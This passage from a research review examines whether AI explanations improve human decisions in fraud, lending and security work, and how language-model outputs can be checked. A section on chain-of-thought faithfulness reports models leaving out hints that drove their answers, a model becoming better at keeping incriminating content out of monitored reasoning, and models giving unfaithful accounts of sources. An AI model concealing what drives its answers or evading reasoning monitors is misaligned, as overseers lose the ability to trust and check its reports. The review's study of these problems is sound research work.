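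The two experiments conflict mainly on the effect of the score, which lowered accuracy by 11 points in the first and raised it by almost 6 in the second. The different fraud rates explain only part of this. If analysts in the first experiment had caught the same share of frauds and declined the same share of honest payments in a queue with 15% fraud, their accuracy would have been about 77% with the data alone, 72% with the score and 78% to 80% with explanations. The figure for data alone almost exactly matches the second experiment's, but the score would still have lowered accuracy.

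Balancing the sample probably also made the score poorly calibrated. Payments with scores that usually meant a 15% chance of fraud now had a 50% chance, so analysts who knew the system well would have read them as safer than they were. This would explain why they caught fewer frauds with the score, but not why they also declined slightly more honest payments. Chance may also have contributed, as the first experiment had only 200 payments in each of the relevant conditions.

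The second experiment is better evidence of the score's effect in a live queue because it had a realistic fraud rate and larger samples. The first shows what can go wrong when the fraud rate changes but the score stays the same.

### Limits of both experiments

The most obvious limit is that the study had only three analysts, although Amarasinghe and colleagues used everyone available for this work. Their results on speed held up when they adjusted statistically for differences between the three, but that adjustment cannot show how a fourth analyst would respond or whether newcomers would benefit more than experienced staff.

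Every analyst also went through the stages in the same order, so the effects of new information and practice can't be separated. In a later trial, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found that people got faster as they reviewed more cases, so practice may explain some of the increase in speed attributed to the score. In the second experiment, the analysts saw TreeSHAP explanations first and placebos last. The researchers suspect that the analysts had learned to ignore explanations by then, which would make the placebos look better than they were.

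*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) describes designs that could reduce this problem. In a crossover design, researchers randomise the order in which each person goes through the conditions. In an interleaved design, they randomise the condition for each case separately, so an analyst might see an explanation on one alert and only a score on the next.

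Both experiments also covered only payments that the model was unsure about. In the second, the model scored payments from 0 to 1,000, and the system automatically approved those below 500 and declined those above 617. Nearly all the scores analysts saw therefore fell within a narrow range and did little to help them tell payments apart. An explanation might be more useful when a model is confident and wrong, as with the honest emigrant whose payment scores 0.85, but neither experiment tested such cases.

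### What the analysts asked for

After the second experiment, the researchers interviewed all three analysts, who had each used the explanations differently. One found them helpful for deciding where to look, but paid closer attention only if they consistently made sense. Another stopped using any explanation that did not make sense, and worked faster that way. The third read them carefully and checked them against the payment data, but expected to speed up if they proved trustworthy. The analysts would probably do less of this checking at work, so explanations may slow them down less there than in the experiment.

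The analysts wanted evidence to help them decide when to trust an explanation. They suggested showing how accurate it had been on earlier payments and whether the highlighted inputs matched the way their team usually made decisions. They also wanted an easy way to check each reason against the rest of the data.

Their other main request was for the tool to use the explanation to bring the relevant details together in one window. The explanations had instead added a panel to a long page that the analysts still had to scroll through. A single window might save time even if it did not improve their decisions.

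The analysts also got no feedback during the experiment, whereas at work managers review their performance and show them payments they got wrong. The analysts might have learned to use the explanations better with practice and feedback. Their goals at work also change with the client and the season, for instance when reviews have to be faster around Black Friday, so no single set of costs in the regret formula would always match those goals.

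### Later trials

The largest later trial is by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, who also work with Feedzai. It randomised the conditions for each participant to avoid the fixed order, and collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people. The screen showed the model's score, a bar chart of the four largest Shapley values and short written reasons. A control condition left out the explanation.

None of the eight versions of Shapley values significantly improved accuracy, but three clearly raised confidence. The version that fills in missing inputs based on the known ones raised it most, multiplying the odds of a higher confidence rating by 1.58. Someone who would otherwise report strong confidence in 40% of cases would report it in about 51%. Accuracy depended much more on how far the model's score was from the truth than on the explanations. People may have followed the score when it was wrong,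 or the cases that were hard for the model may have been hard for them too.

Only five of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts, and four of the five datasets covered other topics, such as income and maternal health. The pooled results show that the pattern is not limited to three analysts at one retailer, but they are weaker evidence about professionals working on their own cases.

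Evidence from live work is even scarcer. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Singapore bank OCBC for finding money mules, people whose accounts receive stolen money and pass it on. The bank first gave its analysts charts of SHAP values, which they found slow to interpret. It then had a language model turn the ten largest SHAP values into a written explanation, so that "txn_credit_p7d_p180d_ratio_sum: SHAP = +0.34" became a remark about a sudden rise in incoming money. The analysts said the written version took less effort and helped them judge quickly whether an alert was plausible.

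In a month of use, three full-time analysts confirmed 89% of alerts as mules, compared with 61% under the old rule-based system. Alerts rose from 211 to 302 a month, so confirmed cases roughly doubled, from about 129 to about 269. These results are impressive for the system as a whole, but they don't isolate the effect of the explanations, because the bank replaced its rules with a new model at the same time and did not test that model without explanations. The analysts had also read the written explanations when they confirmed alerts, so persuasive explanations alone could have raised the confirmation rate.

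That risk is practical because the accounts contained mistakes. In a separate test on 20 confirmed cases, evaluators rated the chosen language model's factual accuracy at 4.20 out of 5 on average. The errors across the three language models tested included attributions exaggerated tenfold.

Other recent work on financial crime has focused on the systems themselves. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) estimates investigators' workload from the share of money-laundering alerts that its system passes on for monitoring or escalation. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026), which combines explanations with an AI agent that investigates cases, acknowledges that only a study with fraud analysts could show whether the system's evidence improves reviews or shortens investigations.

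## Do explanations improve decisions in other settings?

The fraud experiments had only three participants, so their results might reflect those analysts or that job more than explanations in general. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) covers other people and tasks. It pools 27 articles that tested how accurately people made decisions with and without explanations. About 4,600 people took part in the comparisons with no AI support, and about 7,700 in the comparisons with AI alone.

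### The average effect

Some tasks are harder than others, and people's results vary more on some than on others, so a meta-analysis needs a common scale. Haag used the standardised mean difference (SMD):

SMD = (average accuracy with explanations − average accuracy in the comparison group) / standard deviation of accuracy

The standard deviation measures how much accuracy varies from person to person. If it is 10 percentage points and the comparison group gets 70% right, an SMD of 0.52 means that people with explanations get 75.2% right. The last column of the table is based on the same assumption.

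| Comparison | SMD | 95% confidence interval | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations against no support | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 | 5.2 points |
| AI with explanations against AI alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 | 0.9 points |
| The same, only studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 | 0.5 points |

The 0.52 combines the benefit of the AI with the benefit of its explanations. The 0.09 better reflects what explanations add, and it is very small. If accuracy follows a bell curve, a random person given AI with explanations would do better than one given AI without them about 53% of the time, when 50% would mean no difference.

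Even that figure may be too high. Haag checked each study for flaws such as unclear random assignment, dropping participants after assignment and selective reporting. The SMD was 0.28 in studies at high risk of bias but only 0.05 in those at low risk, where it was not significant. The interval for the low-risk studies goes up to 0.14, which is consistent with a modest average benefit but not a large one. *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2024), an earlier version with 14 papers, also found an SMD of 0.09, so adding studies has barely changed the estimate.

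The type of explanation made no significant difference. Compared with AI alone, the SMD was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar cases and −0.02 for counterfactuals. Only the estimate for attributions was significant by itself, but the other two were much less precise, so this doesn't show that attributions work better.

The meta-analysis covers only classification tasks, in which each decision is right or wrong, and measures only accuracy. It therefore can't show whether explanations save time, help people learn or make a decision easier to defend to a customer. It also leaves out experiments in which the same people tried several kinds of support, as the fraud analysts did. Some of the "AI alone" groups saw a confidence score while others saw only the AI's answer, so the meta-analysis doesn't always compare explanations with a score alone.

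### How explanations help and harm

An average close to zero can hide effects that cancel each other out. An explanation can help an analyst find an error, such as an old phone that the bank has recorded as new, by showing which fields are worth checking.

The same explanation takes time to read, and it may lead the analyst to overlook information the model didn't use, such as a note that the customer reported a stolen card last week. Haag describes an experiment on investment decisions in which attributions changed how much weight people gave to different facts and sometimes made their decisions worse.

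An explanation can also make a wrong answer more believable. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023), a review of the research, cites studies in which the mere presence of an explanation increased trust, in one case regardless of the explanation's quality. This encourages over-reliance, which means accepting incorrect AI output.

In an experiment, extra trust in the AI can easily be mistaken for better judgement. Suppose people working alone are right 65% of the time, and an explanation makes them follow the AI in 90% of cases instead of 70%, whether or not the AI is right. If the AI is right 80% of the time, their accuracy rises from 75.5% to 78.5%. If it is right 50% of the time, their accuracy falls from 54.5% to 51.5%. The explanation improves accuracy in the first case even though it doesn't help people tell good advice from bad.

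Fok and Weld identified a group of studies in which explanations improved people's decisions, but the AI was much more accurate than the people, and the two together never did better than the AI alone. The participants may simply have deferred to the AI more often. To check this, researchers need to count separately how often people accept right and wrong advice.

### Car prices

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, did this with an AI that was right exactly half the time. They asked 200 people recruited online to judge whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants gave an initial answer, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. Just over half of them (102) also saw SHAP attributions for a few of the car's features. The model was 98% accurate on unaltered inputs, so the researchers tampered with some inputs to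 produce enough mistakes. Participants weren't told during the task whether any answer was right.

Across both groups, participants changed a wrong answer to a right one an average of 0.6 times and a right answer to a wrong one 1.0 times. The AI's advice therefore made their answers slightly less accurate overall, even though everyone had committed to an answer before seeing it.

Matschak and colleagues attribute part of the harm to how people saw the AI. In a questionnaire after the task, people who found the AI more transparent also tended to trust its competence more and to hold it more responsible for the outcome. In the researchers' statistical model, transparency was linked to more harmful switches through trust (+0.21) and responsibility (+0.22), but to fewer once the model controlled for these attitudes (−0.26). The total was +0.17, so greater transparency was associated with more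 harmful switches overall.

This account of how an explanation can mislead is plausible, but the experiment only partly tests it. The researchers randomly assigned who saw explanations, but they could not control how much people trusted the AI. The switching may therefore have led to the trust, since someone who had just followed the AI several times might say afterwards that it seemed competent. The explanations made little difference. Their correlation with harmful switches was 0.105, or about 1.14 harmful switches per person with explanations and 0.85 without. In a sample of 200, chance could produce a gap of that size.

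The task also had low stakes, so it can't show whether explanations matter more in high-stakes work, an idea Wanner, Herm and colleagues had proposed to test.

### Loans and job applicants

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users’ decisions*, compared more kinds of explanation. They recruited 288 people, most with little experience of lending, and divided them into six groups. One group had no AI. Another saw the AI's prediction, its confidence and its accuracy on test data (83%). The other four also saw, respectively, similar cases, SHAP attributions, a rule from the Anchors method and counterfactuals. Each person judged eight practice loans with feedback, then accepted or rejected eight more without feedback.

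No group was significantly more accurate than the others by the study's strict standard, though the counterfactual group came closest. An unplanned analysis suggested that counterfactuals helped mainly when the AI was wrong. Participants also found them harder to understand than attributions. Cau and Spano mention other research in which the explanations that people found easy to understand were also more misleading, so popularity with users is a poor reason to choose a format.

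The results for the eight loans show how much the AI's stated confidence influenced people. The table averages these results over everyone who had AI support.

| AI's advice | AI's confidence | Number of loans | People who followed the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | High | 2 | 88% |
| Right | Low | 3 | 57% |
| Wrong | High | 2 | 79% |
| Wrong | Low | 1 | 72% |

People followed the AI's advice more often when it was wrong (77% of the time) than when it was right (69%). Their average accuracy was about 52%, lower than the 62.5% (five of the eight loans) they would have got by always agreeing with the AI.

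The AI's confidence was a bad guide to its accuracy on these loans. It was right on two of the four where it was highly confident and on three of the four where it was not. The researchers chose the loans to see what happens when an AI performs worse in use than in testing. People still followed the AI much more readily when its confidence was high, and explanations did not significantly improve people's accuracy. A fraud team could face the same situation once its model's calibration is out of date.

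Cau and Spano (2025) also ran a hiring study, *The Influence of Curiosity Traits and On-Demand Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, which let people request explanations instead of showing them automatically. The four types explained the individual decision, the training data, the model as a whole together with the decision, or a mixture of these. None was significantly better than the others at improving accuracy or reducing over-reliance. Every group could request explanations, so the experiment doesn't show whether explanations are better than none. People who asked for help were less confident in their decisions.

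The researchers later combined data from both tasks in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025). When the AI was right but its confidence was low, their model implies that people made the right decision about 59% of the time with an explanation of the individual case, compared with 49% with a general explanation, such as a rule. Following correct advice more often is useful, but good judgement also requires rejecting wrong advice.

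For the other half, they looked at 133 decisions in which the AI was wrong and had low confidence. Explanations of the individual case seemed to protect people who dislike effortful thinking and to mislead people who enjoy it. An analyst who likes puzzles, for example, might find reasons to believe a bad explanation. The finding needs replication before anyone designs a tool around it. According to the paper's text, people copied the wrong answer 11% to 28% of the time, but its coefficients imply 62% to 81% for the hiring task.

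### Security alerts

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) reports the most encouraging result for analysts. The 24 participants were 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in IT security. They sorted simulated alerts into real threats, harmless anomalies and false positives, using four displays in rotating order. Two senior analysts had decided the correct answers beforehand.

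The confidence display used bars and colours. The prose display gave two or three sentences of reasoning written by a language model. The counterfactual display showed what would have changed the AI's recommendation, sometimes with sliders for trying out other values. The layered display started with a confidence bar and let people open the reasoning underneath.

| Display | Accuracy | Time per alert | Workload (0–100) | Trust (0–100) | Judgements changed |
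|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 65% | 18.4 s | 37.5 | 54.2 | 12% |
| Prose reasons | 71% | 16.7 s | 42.1 | 62.7 | 18% |
| Counterfactuals | 78% | 21.2 s | 58.3 | 71.4 | 19% |
| Layered | 82% | 19.1 s | 49.6 | 77.9 | 23% |

Decisions were significantly more accurate with the layered display and the counterfactuals than with the other two, but the difference between the layered display and the counterfactuals was not significant. Counterfactuals took the most effort, though one analyst said they "tell me how much I should care." Over 1,000 alerts, they would take about 47 minutes longer than the confidence display, which a security team might gladly accept for 130 more correct decisions. Prose was the quickest to read, but Rajhans reports that novices sometimes accepted it uncritically.

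A gain of 17 points is far larger than the average in Haag's meta-analysis, and there are several reasons to doubt that it would hold up in a real security team. No group worked without explanations. Even with the confidence display, the closest to a score-only condition, people could hover over the bar to see how hypothetical changes would affect the AI's confidence. Rajhans doesn't report how accurate the AI was, so the better displays may just have persuaded people to follow good advice. The trust scores can't settle this, because the questionnaire measured how much people trusted the system and not whether they trusted it at the right moments. The share of changed judgements can't settle it either, because it doesn't show how many were improvements.

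Each person judged only four alerts with each display, so individual accuracy could only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Scores that coarse normally vary a lot by chance. The F statistic compares the differences between displays with the remaining variation. With these averages, chance variation alone would give an F of about 3, but Rajhans reports 18.4, which would require unusually uniform behavior from the participants. The paper describes rotating the order of the displays but not which alerts appeared in each, so one display may have had easier alerts.

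Rajhans works for Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products, and so has a professional interest in the subject. However, the sample is described in the paper as small, and trials in working security teams are recommended. The layered display is a good candidate for such a trial, but the study doesn't yet show that it would help experienced analysts, because half the participants were students and the main results combine the two groups.

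### Explanations that people can check

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person check the answer. In their example, an AI says that a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, people must either trust it or solve the maze themselves. If the AI also draws the route, they can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. They can then accept the AI's answer when the route works and work on the mazes where it doesn't.

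To support the argument, they listed 29 tasks from earlier studies and asked whether people with AI explanations did better than both people alone and the AI alone. In five of the tasks, explanations let people check the AI's answer, and people with explanations beat both benchmarks in all five. These tasks were solving mazes, answering quiz questions, answering questions from Wikipedia and two kinds of multiple-choice test. People with explanations beat both benchmarks in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three, people who saw only the AI's answers and confidence scores did so too.

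The first fraud experiment is one of the failures, which is unsurprising because attributions explain the score, not who made the payment.

For an explanation to help, checking the AI's answer also has to take less effort than doing the task from scratch. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this in five maze experiments with 731 people and a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance on harder mazes but not on easy ones, probably because people could solve an easy maze about as quickly as they could check the route. The reduction was greater when the explanation was easier to follow, and people also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them more money.

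These results suggest that people often over-rely on an AI because they choose not to spend effort checking it, and that they will check it if doing so is quick and worthwhile. This fits the disappointing results elsewhere, as with the loan applications, where each file had eleven attributes and an explanation added more to read without settling whether the applicant would repay.

Designers can also force people to think, for example by making them wait before they see an explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which such measures reduced over-reliance but also made people reject correct advice more often. Participants did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, which is another reason not to judge a tool by user satisfaction alone.

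The case for checkable explanations is strong for mazes but weaker for analysts' work. Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed checking, and the five successful tasks share other features, such as having clear right or wrong answers. None of the five is professional casework. Rajhans's counterfactuals would also be an exception if their benefit were confirmed, because knowing what would lower an alert's priority doesn't establish whether the threat is real.

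Still, the idea gives designers something specific to try with experts. A fraud tool could show the customer's device history next to "new device", so the analyst could see within seconds whether the bank had failed to recognise an old phone. A security tool that reports regular contact with an unknown server could show the timestamped log entries. In both cases, the analyst would check a fact about the case instead of a number about the model.

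Such checks often work in only one direction. A valid route proves that a maze has an exit, but a faulty route doesn't prove that it has none. Similarly, finding the old phone in the device history would show that the alert was based on a mistake, but finding no match would not prove fraud. An analyst can't check a forecast of a country's foreign policy ten years from now in this way, so an explanation can at best help the analyst check the reports behind it.

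## What can be opened when the tool is a language model?

Being able to check the reports behind an answer matters even more when the tool is a language model, a network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Analysts use these models to summarise reports, sort alerts and draft assessments. Evidence from real workplaces is thin. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviews 87 core studies, 20 of them on language models and other generative AI. Only a small subset of the 87 had field evidence from working security teams.

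### Why feature attribution suits these tools poorly

A fraud model has a fixed list of inputs and one score, so an attribution needs only one number per input. When a language model summarizes a report, there is no single score to divide up, and each word depends on the report and on the summary so far. Linking every word of a 200-word summary to every word of a 3,000-word report would take 600,000 numbers and, as with a fraud score, they wouldn't show whether the result is right. The Lincoln Laboratory users struggled with highlighted words even when the tool produced only a few scores per file.

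Attribution works better when a language model only has to choose a label, such as "suspicious" or "normal". *Responsible LLM Deployment for High-Stake Decisions by Decentralized Technologies and Human-AI Interactions* (2025) lists SHAP, LIME and several gradient-based methods for this, and cites work on anomaly detection with Llama and Mistral, which are open-weight models whose parameters anyone can download. Customers of a closed commercial model can't access its gradients, and LIME or Kernel SHAP could need thousands of paid queries to explain one output.

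### What a tool can show instead

Some explanations let the analyst check the answer, and others describe how the model reached it. A correct citation lets the analyst check a claim, even if the model wrote the claim from memory and found the source afterwards. An accurate account of the model's reasoning would show how it reached the answer, but that reasoning could still be wrong.

| What the tool shows | What it reveals | Who can get it from a closed model | How it fails |
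|---|---|---|---|
| Sources and citations | Where to check a claim | Any user, if the tool supplies them | The source is real but doesn't support the claim |
| Log of searches and tool calls | What the system looked for, opened and did | Whoever runs the tools, or customers if the vendor passes it on | It doesn't show which text affected the answer |
| Confidence estimate | How sure the model claims to be, or how much its answers vary | Any user can ask for a figure or repeat the question; token probabilities depend on the vendor | The model can be confidently or consistently wrong |
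| Stated reasoning | The steps the model wrote before answering | Customers usually get a summary; the vendor and a few outside evaluators can read the full text | It can leave out what drove the answer |
| Internal features | Activity in the network that researchers have linked to concepts | The vendor | The labels are approximate and rarely identify a cause |

### Tracing a claim to its source

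Suppose the bank's analyst asks an assistant to summarise the customer's file for the payment that scored 0.85. The summary includes the sentence "The customer told the bank on 3 May that they had moved to Spain", with a link to a call note. The note reads: "3 May. Caller passed security questions. Moving to Spain in June, asked how to update address. Number not on file."

| Part of the claim | What the note records | Supported? |
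|---|---|---|
| On 3 May | The call took place on 3 May | Yes |
| The customer told the bank | A caller passed the security questions, from an unknown number | Only if the caller was the customer |
| They had moved to Spain | The caller planned to move in June | No |

These differences could change the decision. A completed move would innocently explain the new device and the foreign address, but a thief preparing to take over the account might make this same call. The analyst can find the problem in seconds by opening the note.

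A more careful summary would say that a caller who passed the security questions planned to move to Spain in June, all of which the note supports. But the citation still wouldn't explain why the model used this note, or show that it had left out another from 5 May in which the customer reported a stolen card. Citations are much less useful for finding what a summary omits than for checking what it includes.

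Dennis Gleeson, the CIA's former strategy director for analytic systems, complained in the agency's journal *Studies in Intelligence* in December 2023 that users could not see what chatbots based their answers on. Many tools now attach links, so the question is now whether the linked pages support the answers.

### How often citations hold up

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models search the web and write reports with citations on 130 research questions. Software matched each claim to its citation, tested whether the link worked, and fetched the page. A language model then judged whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the claim's specific facts.

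| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who clicked a few links and saw pages on the right subject could easily conclude that the report was well sourced. The call note would also pass the link and relevance checks.

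More searching made unsupported claims more common. As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Onweller and colleagues suspect that the models mix up facts when they have to combine information from many pages. A long list of references is therefore a poor sign of reliability.

The vendors have since released newer models. The test was also strict. It counted a claim as unsupported if the judge was uncertain, and it applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, though the citation may have been intended for only some of them.

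Other tests give quite different figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search, and a 2026 benchmark on which the best system reached only 65% for citation quality. The paper itself deals with links to pages that don't exist, a cruder failure that software can catch automatically.

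Part of the spread comes from differences in what counts as support. The grading instructions in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) accept a source if it backs some of a statement's key points, so the claim about Spain would probably pass. They separately penalise factual claims with no citation. A buyer comparing vendors' citation scores needs to know which standard each vendor used.

None of these figures applies directly to a bank's or an agency's own files, because Onweller and colleagues tested only citations to the web. They mention that Anthropic's Citations feature identifies the exact characters a claim refers to in documents the customer supplies. The analyst could then go straight to the line about June, but would still have to read it to check the claim.

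### Logs and confidence estimates

Ordinary software can record each search and tool call as it happens, so a log is more dependable than the model's own description of what it did. If a draft assessment states that no sanctions record matched a name, an analyst can check the log to see whether the system searched the sanctions list at all, and under which spelling. The analyst would also be able to spot a gap like the one described by Hepenstal and colleagues, where a chatbot might search only one region's vehicle records.

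A log cannot show how the model used the text it retrieved. A document the model opened may have had no effect on its answer, and a sentence in the answer may come from training data, which the log does not record. After 150 tool calls, the log is also too long to read in full, so analysts would mostly use it to look up a particular step.

Confidence is harder to express for a summary than for a fraud score, because a single figure cannot cover ten separate claims. The analyst can instead ask the model for a confidence figure on one claim. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites earlier evidence that language models can predict whether they will answer a question correctly, so this figure may be informative. The analyst still needs to check it against past results, like any other score.

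An analyst can also ask the model the same question several times. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model's answers, and its explanations of them, can vary between runs on the same input. If five of ten summaries say the customer has moved and five say the customer plans to, the analyst knows to read the note. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the model may misread the note in the same way in all ten runs.

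### Does the stated reasoning reflect what drove the answer?

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways this text can mislead readers who treat it as an explanation. The model may have reached its answer first and then produced a justification. It may need the extra computation that comes with writing, although the words don't describe that computation. The choice of words may also carry hidden information.

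Researchers can't observe the true reasons directly, so they plant one:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer, say B.
2. Ask it again with a hint, for example that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. If the model switches to C, treat the hint as the cause.
4. Read the reasoning to see whether it acknowledges the hint.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic made the method well known in 2025, building on earlier work by Turpin and colleagues. They found that when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

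In March 2026, Young published a much larger test of 12 open-weight models on 498 questions. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The models ranged from 39.7% (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale), and size made little difference. The type of hint mattered a great deal:

| Hint | Share of reasoning that acknowledged it |
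|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% |
| An expert believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question contain the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got the answer by unauthorised access | 79.4% |

The hints that went unmentioned most often are also the ones most likely to occur in an analyst's work. An analyst who writes "I think this is the same group as last year" has given the model a hint by stating an opinion, and a long conversation contains many of the model's own earlier answers, which can also act as hints.

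The rise from 39% to 69.7% does not show that models have become more honest. Young got 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, the model that had scored 39% in the earlier study, and suggests that more explicit hints, a looser definition of acknowledgement and updates to the model could explain the gap. In a companion paper, Young (2026) graded the same 10,276 cases in three ways, and the results ranged from 69.7% to 82.6%. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also cautions that a model may leave out a hint only because it ran out of room to write everything down.

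It also matters whether an analyst can see the model's reasoning or only its final answer. In a rough keyword count, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero, so an analyst who read only the final answers would have no sign that the hint had played a part.

This is harder to investigate in closed models, because the newest ones generally show customers only a summary of the reasoning. Davies and Bearman report that some developers gave the full text to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, under agreed terms. They recommend similar access for governments and accredited researchers, but a bank is unlikely to get it.

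Developers' reports suggest that the reasoning of some leading models is becoming less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, says the model is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning and better at controlling what it writes there. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so they don't measure how it explains an ordinary summary. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning harder to monitor than that of past models, though still legible and informative. Anthropic's audits consistently find some unfaithful reasoning, but less of it in more powerful models. No developer reports a full set of faithfulness tests, and developers measure faithfulness differently, so the three accounts can't be ranked.

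Language models may misrepresent hostile material that analysts ask them to summarise. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested whether models relayed a source document accurately when it took an opposing view. It found that 65.1% of Claude Sonnet's reasoning chains contained an argument that the source was misinformation, followed by an unfaithful account of it. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, most often failed by changing the content without mentioning the change in its reasoning. An analyst studying propaganda needs to know what it claims, so even a responsible-sounding correction would spoil the summary.

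### Can explanations help people predict the model?

Stated reasons can leave things out and still be useful. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether a model's explanation of one case helps an observer predict its answer to a similar case. The cases came from tables of data on subjects such as heart disease, income and staff turnover, rewritten as short descriptions. They resemble alert triage more closely than exam questions do. Five other language models acted as the observers, and the score was

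gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise an observer's accuracy from 70% to 78%, the gain is 8 of a possible 30 percentage points, or 27% of the possible improvement. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, explanations produced between 11% and 37% of the possible improvement. A model's own explanations also helped more than those written by a different model that had given the same answer.

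However, between about 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five observers. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue and explained that it preferred not to intervene. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved into the men.

An explanation can also describe the case well regardless of how the model reached its answer. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026), language models searched activity records for signs of an attack and explained what they flagged. A separate model scored the explanations against descriptions of the real attacks, with averages between 3.79 and 4.64 out of 5. The scores covered only activity that was part of an attack, so they don't show how convincing the explanations are when the alarm is false, which analysts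 also need to know.

### Features inside the network

Researchers with access to a model's internals can study them directly instead of relying on the model's explanation of its answers. One method, the sparse autoencoder, breaks the network's activity into thousands of features, each with a label such as "legal documents". Newer tools describe the activity in sentences or answer questions about it.

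*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested three such tools on behaviour that models showed without special training. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. After the researchers renamed the parameters "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only one of 30. The misleading names were evidently the main cause.

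The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.8 a record of each behaviour and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Claude's predictions were no better with any of the three tools than with the record alone. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant concept and the behaviour, but almost never linked them. One tool's output explicitly named the cause in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit mattered.

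Internal methods do better on narrower questions. The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier tests where some researchers trained a hidden behaviour into a model and others had to find it. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes a study by Mirtaheri and Belkin from the same year that used probes, simple classifiers trained on a network's activity, to detect whether a model would use a planted hint. Probes applied before the model had written any reasoning did as well as a language model that read all of the reasoning, and probes applied afterwards did better. The network evidently holds information that its written reasoning doesn't make clear. But a probe has to be trained for one question, and an analyst rarely knows in advance which influence to look for.

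For a closed model, only the vendor can use any of these tools, but editing the prompt needs no special access. Karvonen and colleagues' full investigations, with 5 to 15 edits each, cost about $1 to $2. An analyst who suspects that a hunch stated in the prompt has swayed a draft can delete it and run the request again several times to allow for ordinary variation. Comparing the drafts tests the hunch's influence whether or not the hunch appears in the model's reasoning.

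### Language models that explain other models

Some organisations use a language model to put another model's SHAP values into prose, as the bank OCBC does for money-mule alerts. A network-security system in *Interpretable Anomaly-Based DDoS Detection in AI-RAN with XAI and LLMs* (2025) does something similar for alerts about attacks that flood a service with traffic. Its prompt contains the SHAP and LIME tables for the alert, a table of generally important inputs, and instructions to write a readable summary and suggest possible countermeasures. The countermeasures have to come from the language model's general knowledge, because attributions don't show how to stop an attack.

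The language model may misdescribe SHAP's output, which may itself misdescribe the detector. At OCBC, Zhang and colleagues found that language models misread ratios of incoming to outgoing money and exaggerated SHAP values. The model the bank chose averaged only 2.90 out of 5 for covering the important signals. *eX-NIDS* (2025), which had older models explain suspicious network traffic directly from its recorded features, found that some explanations cited values absent from the data. With a basic prompt, Llama 3 referred to the features accurately only about 80% of the time.

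*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) measured such errors systematically in November. Five language models each explained 400 unfavourable decisions about credit, jobs and education, using the three inputs with the largest SHAP values.

| Model | Input's value correct | Direction of effect correct | Order of importance correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
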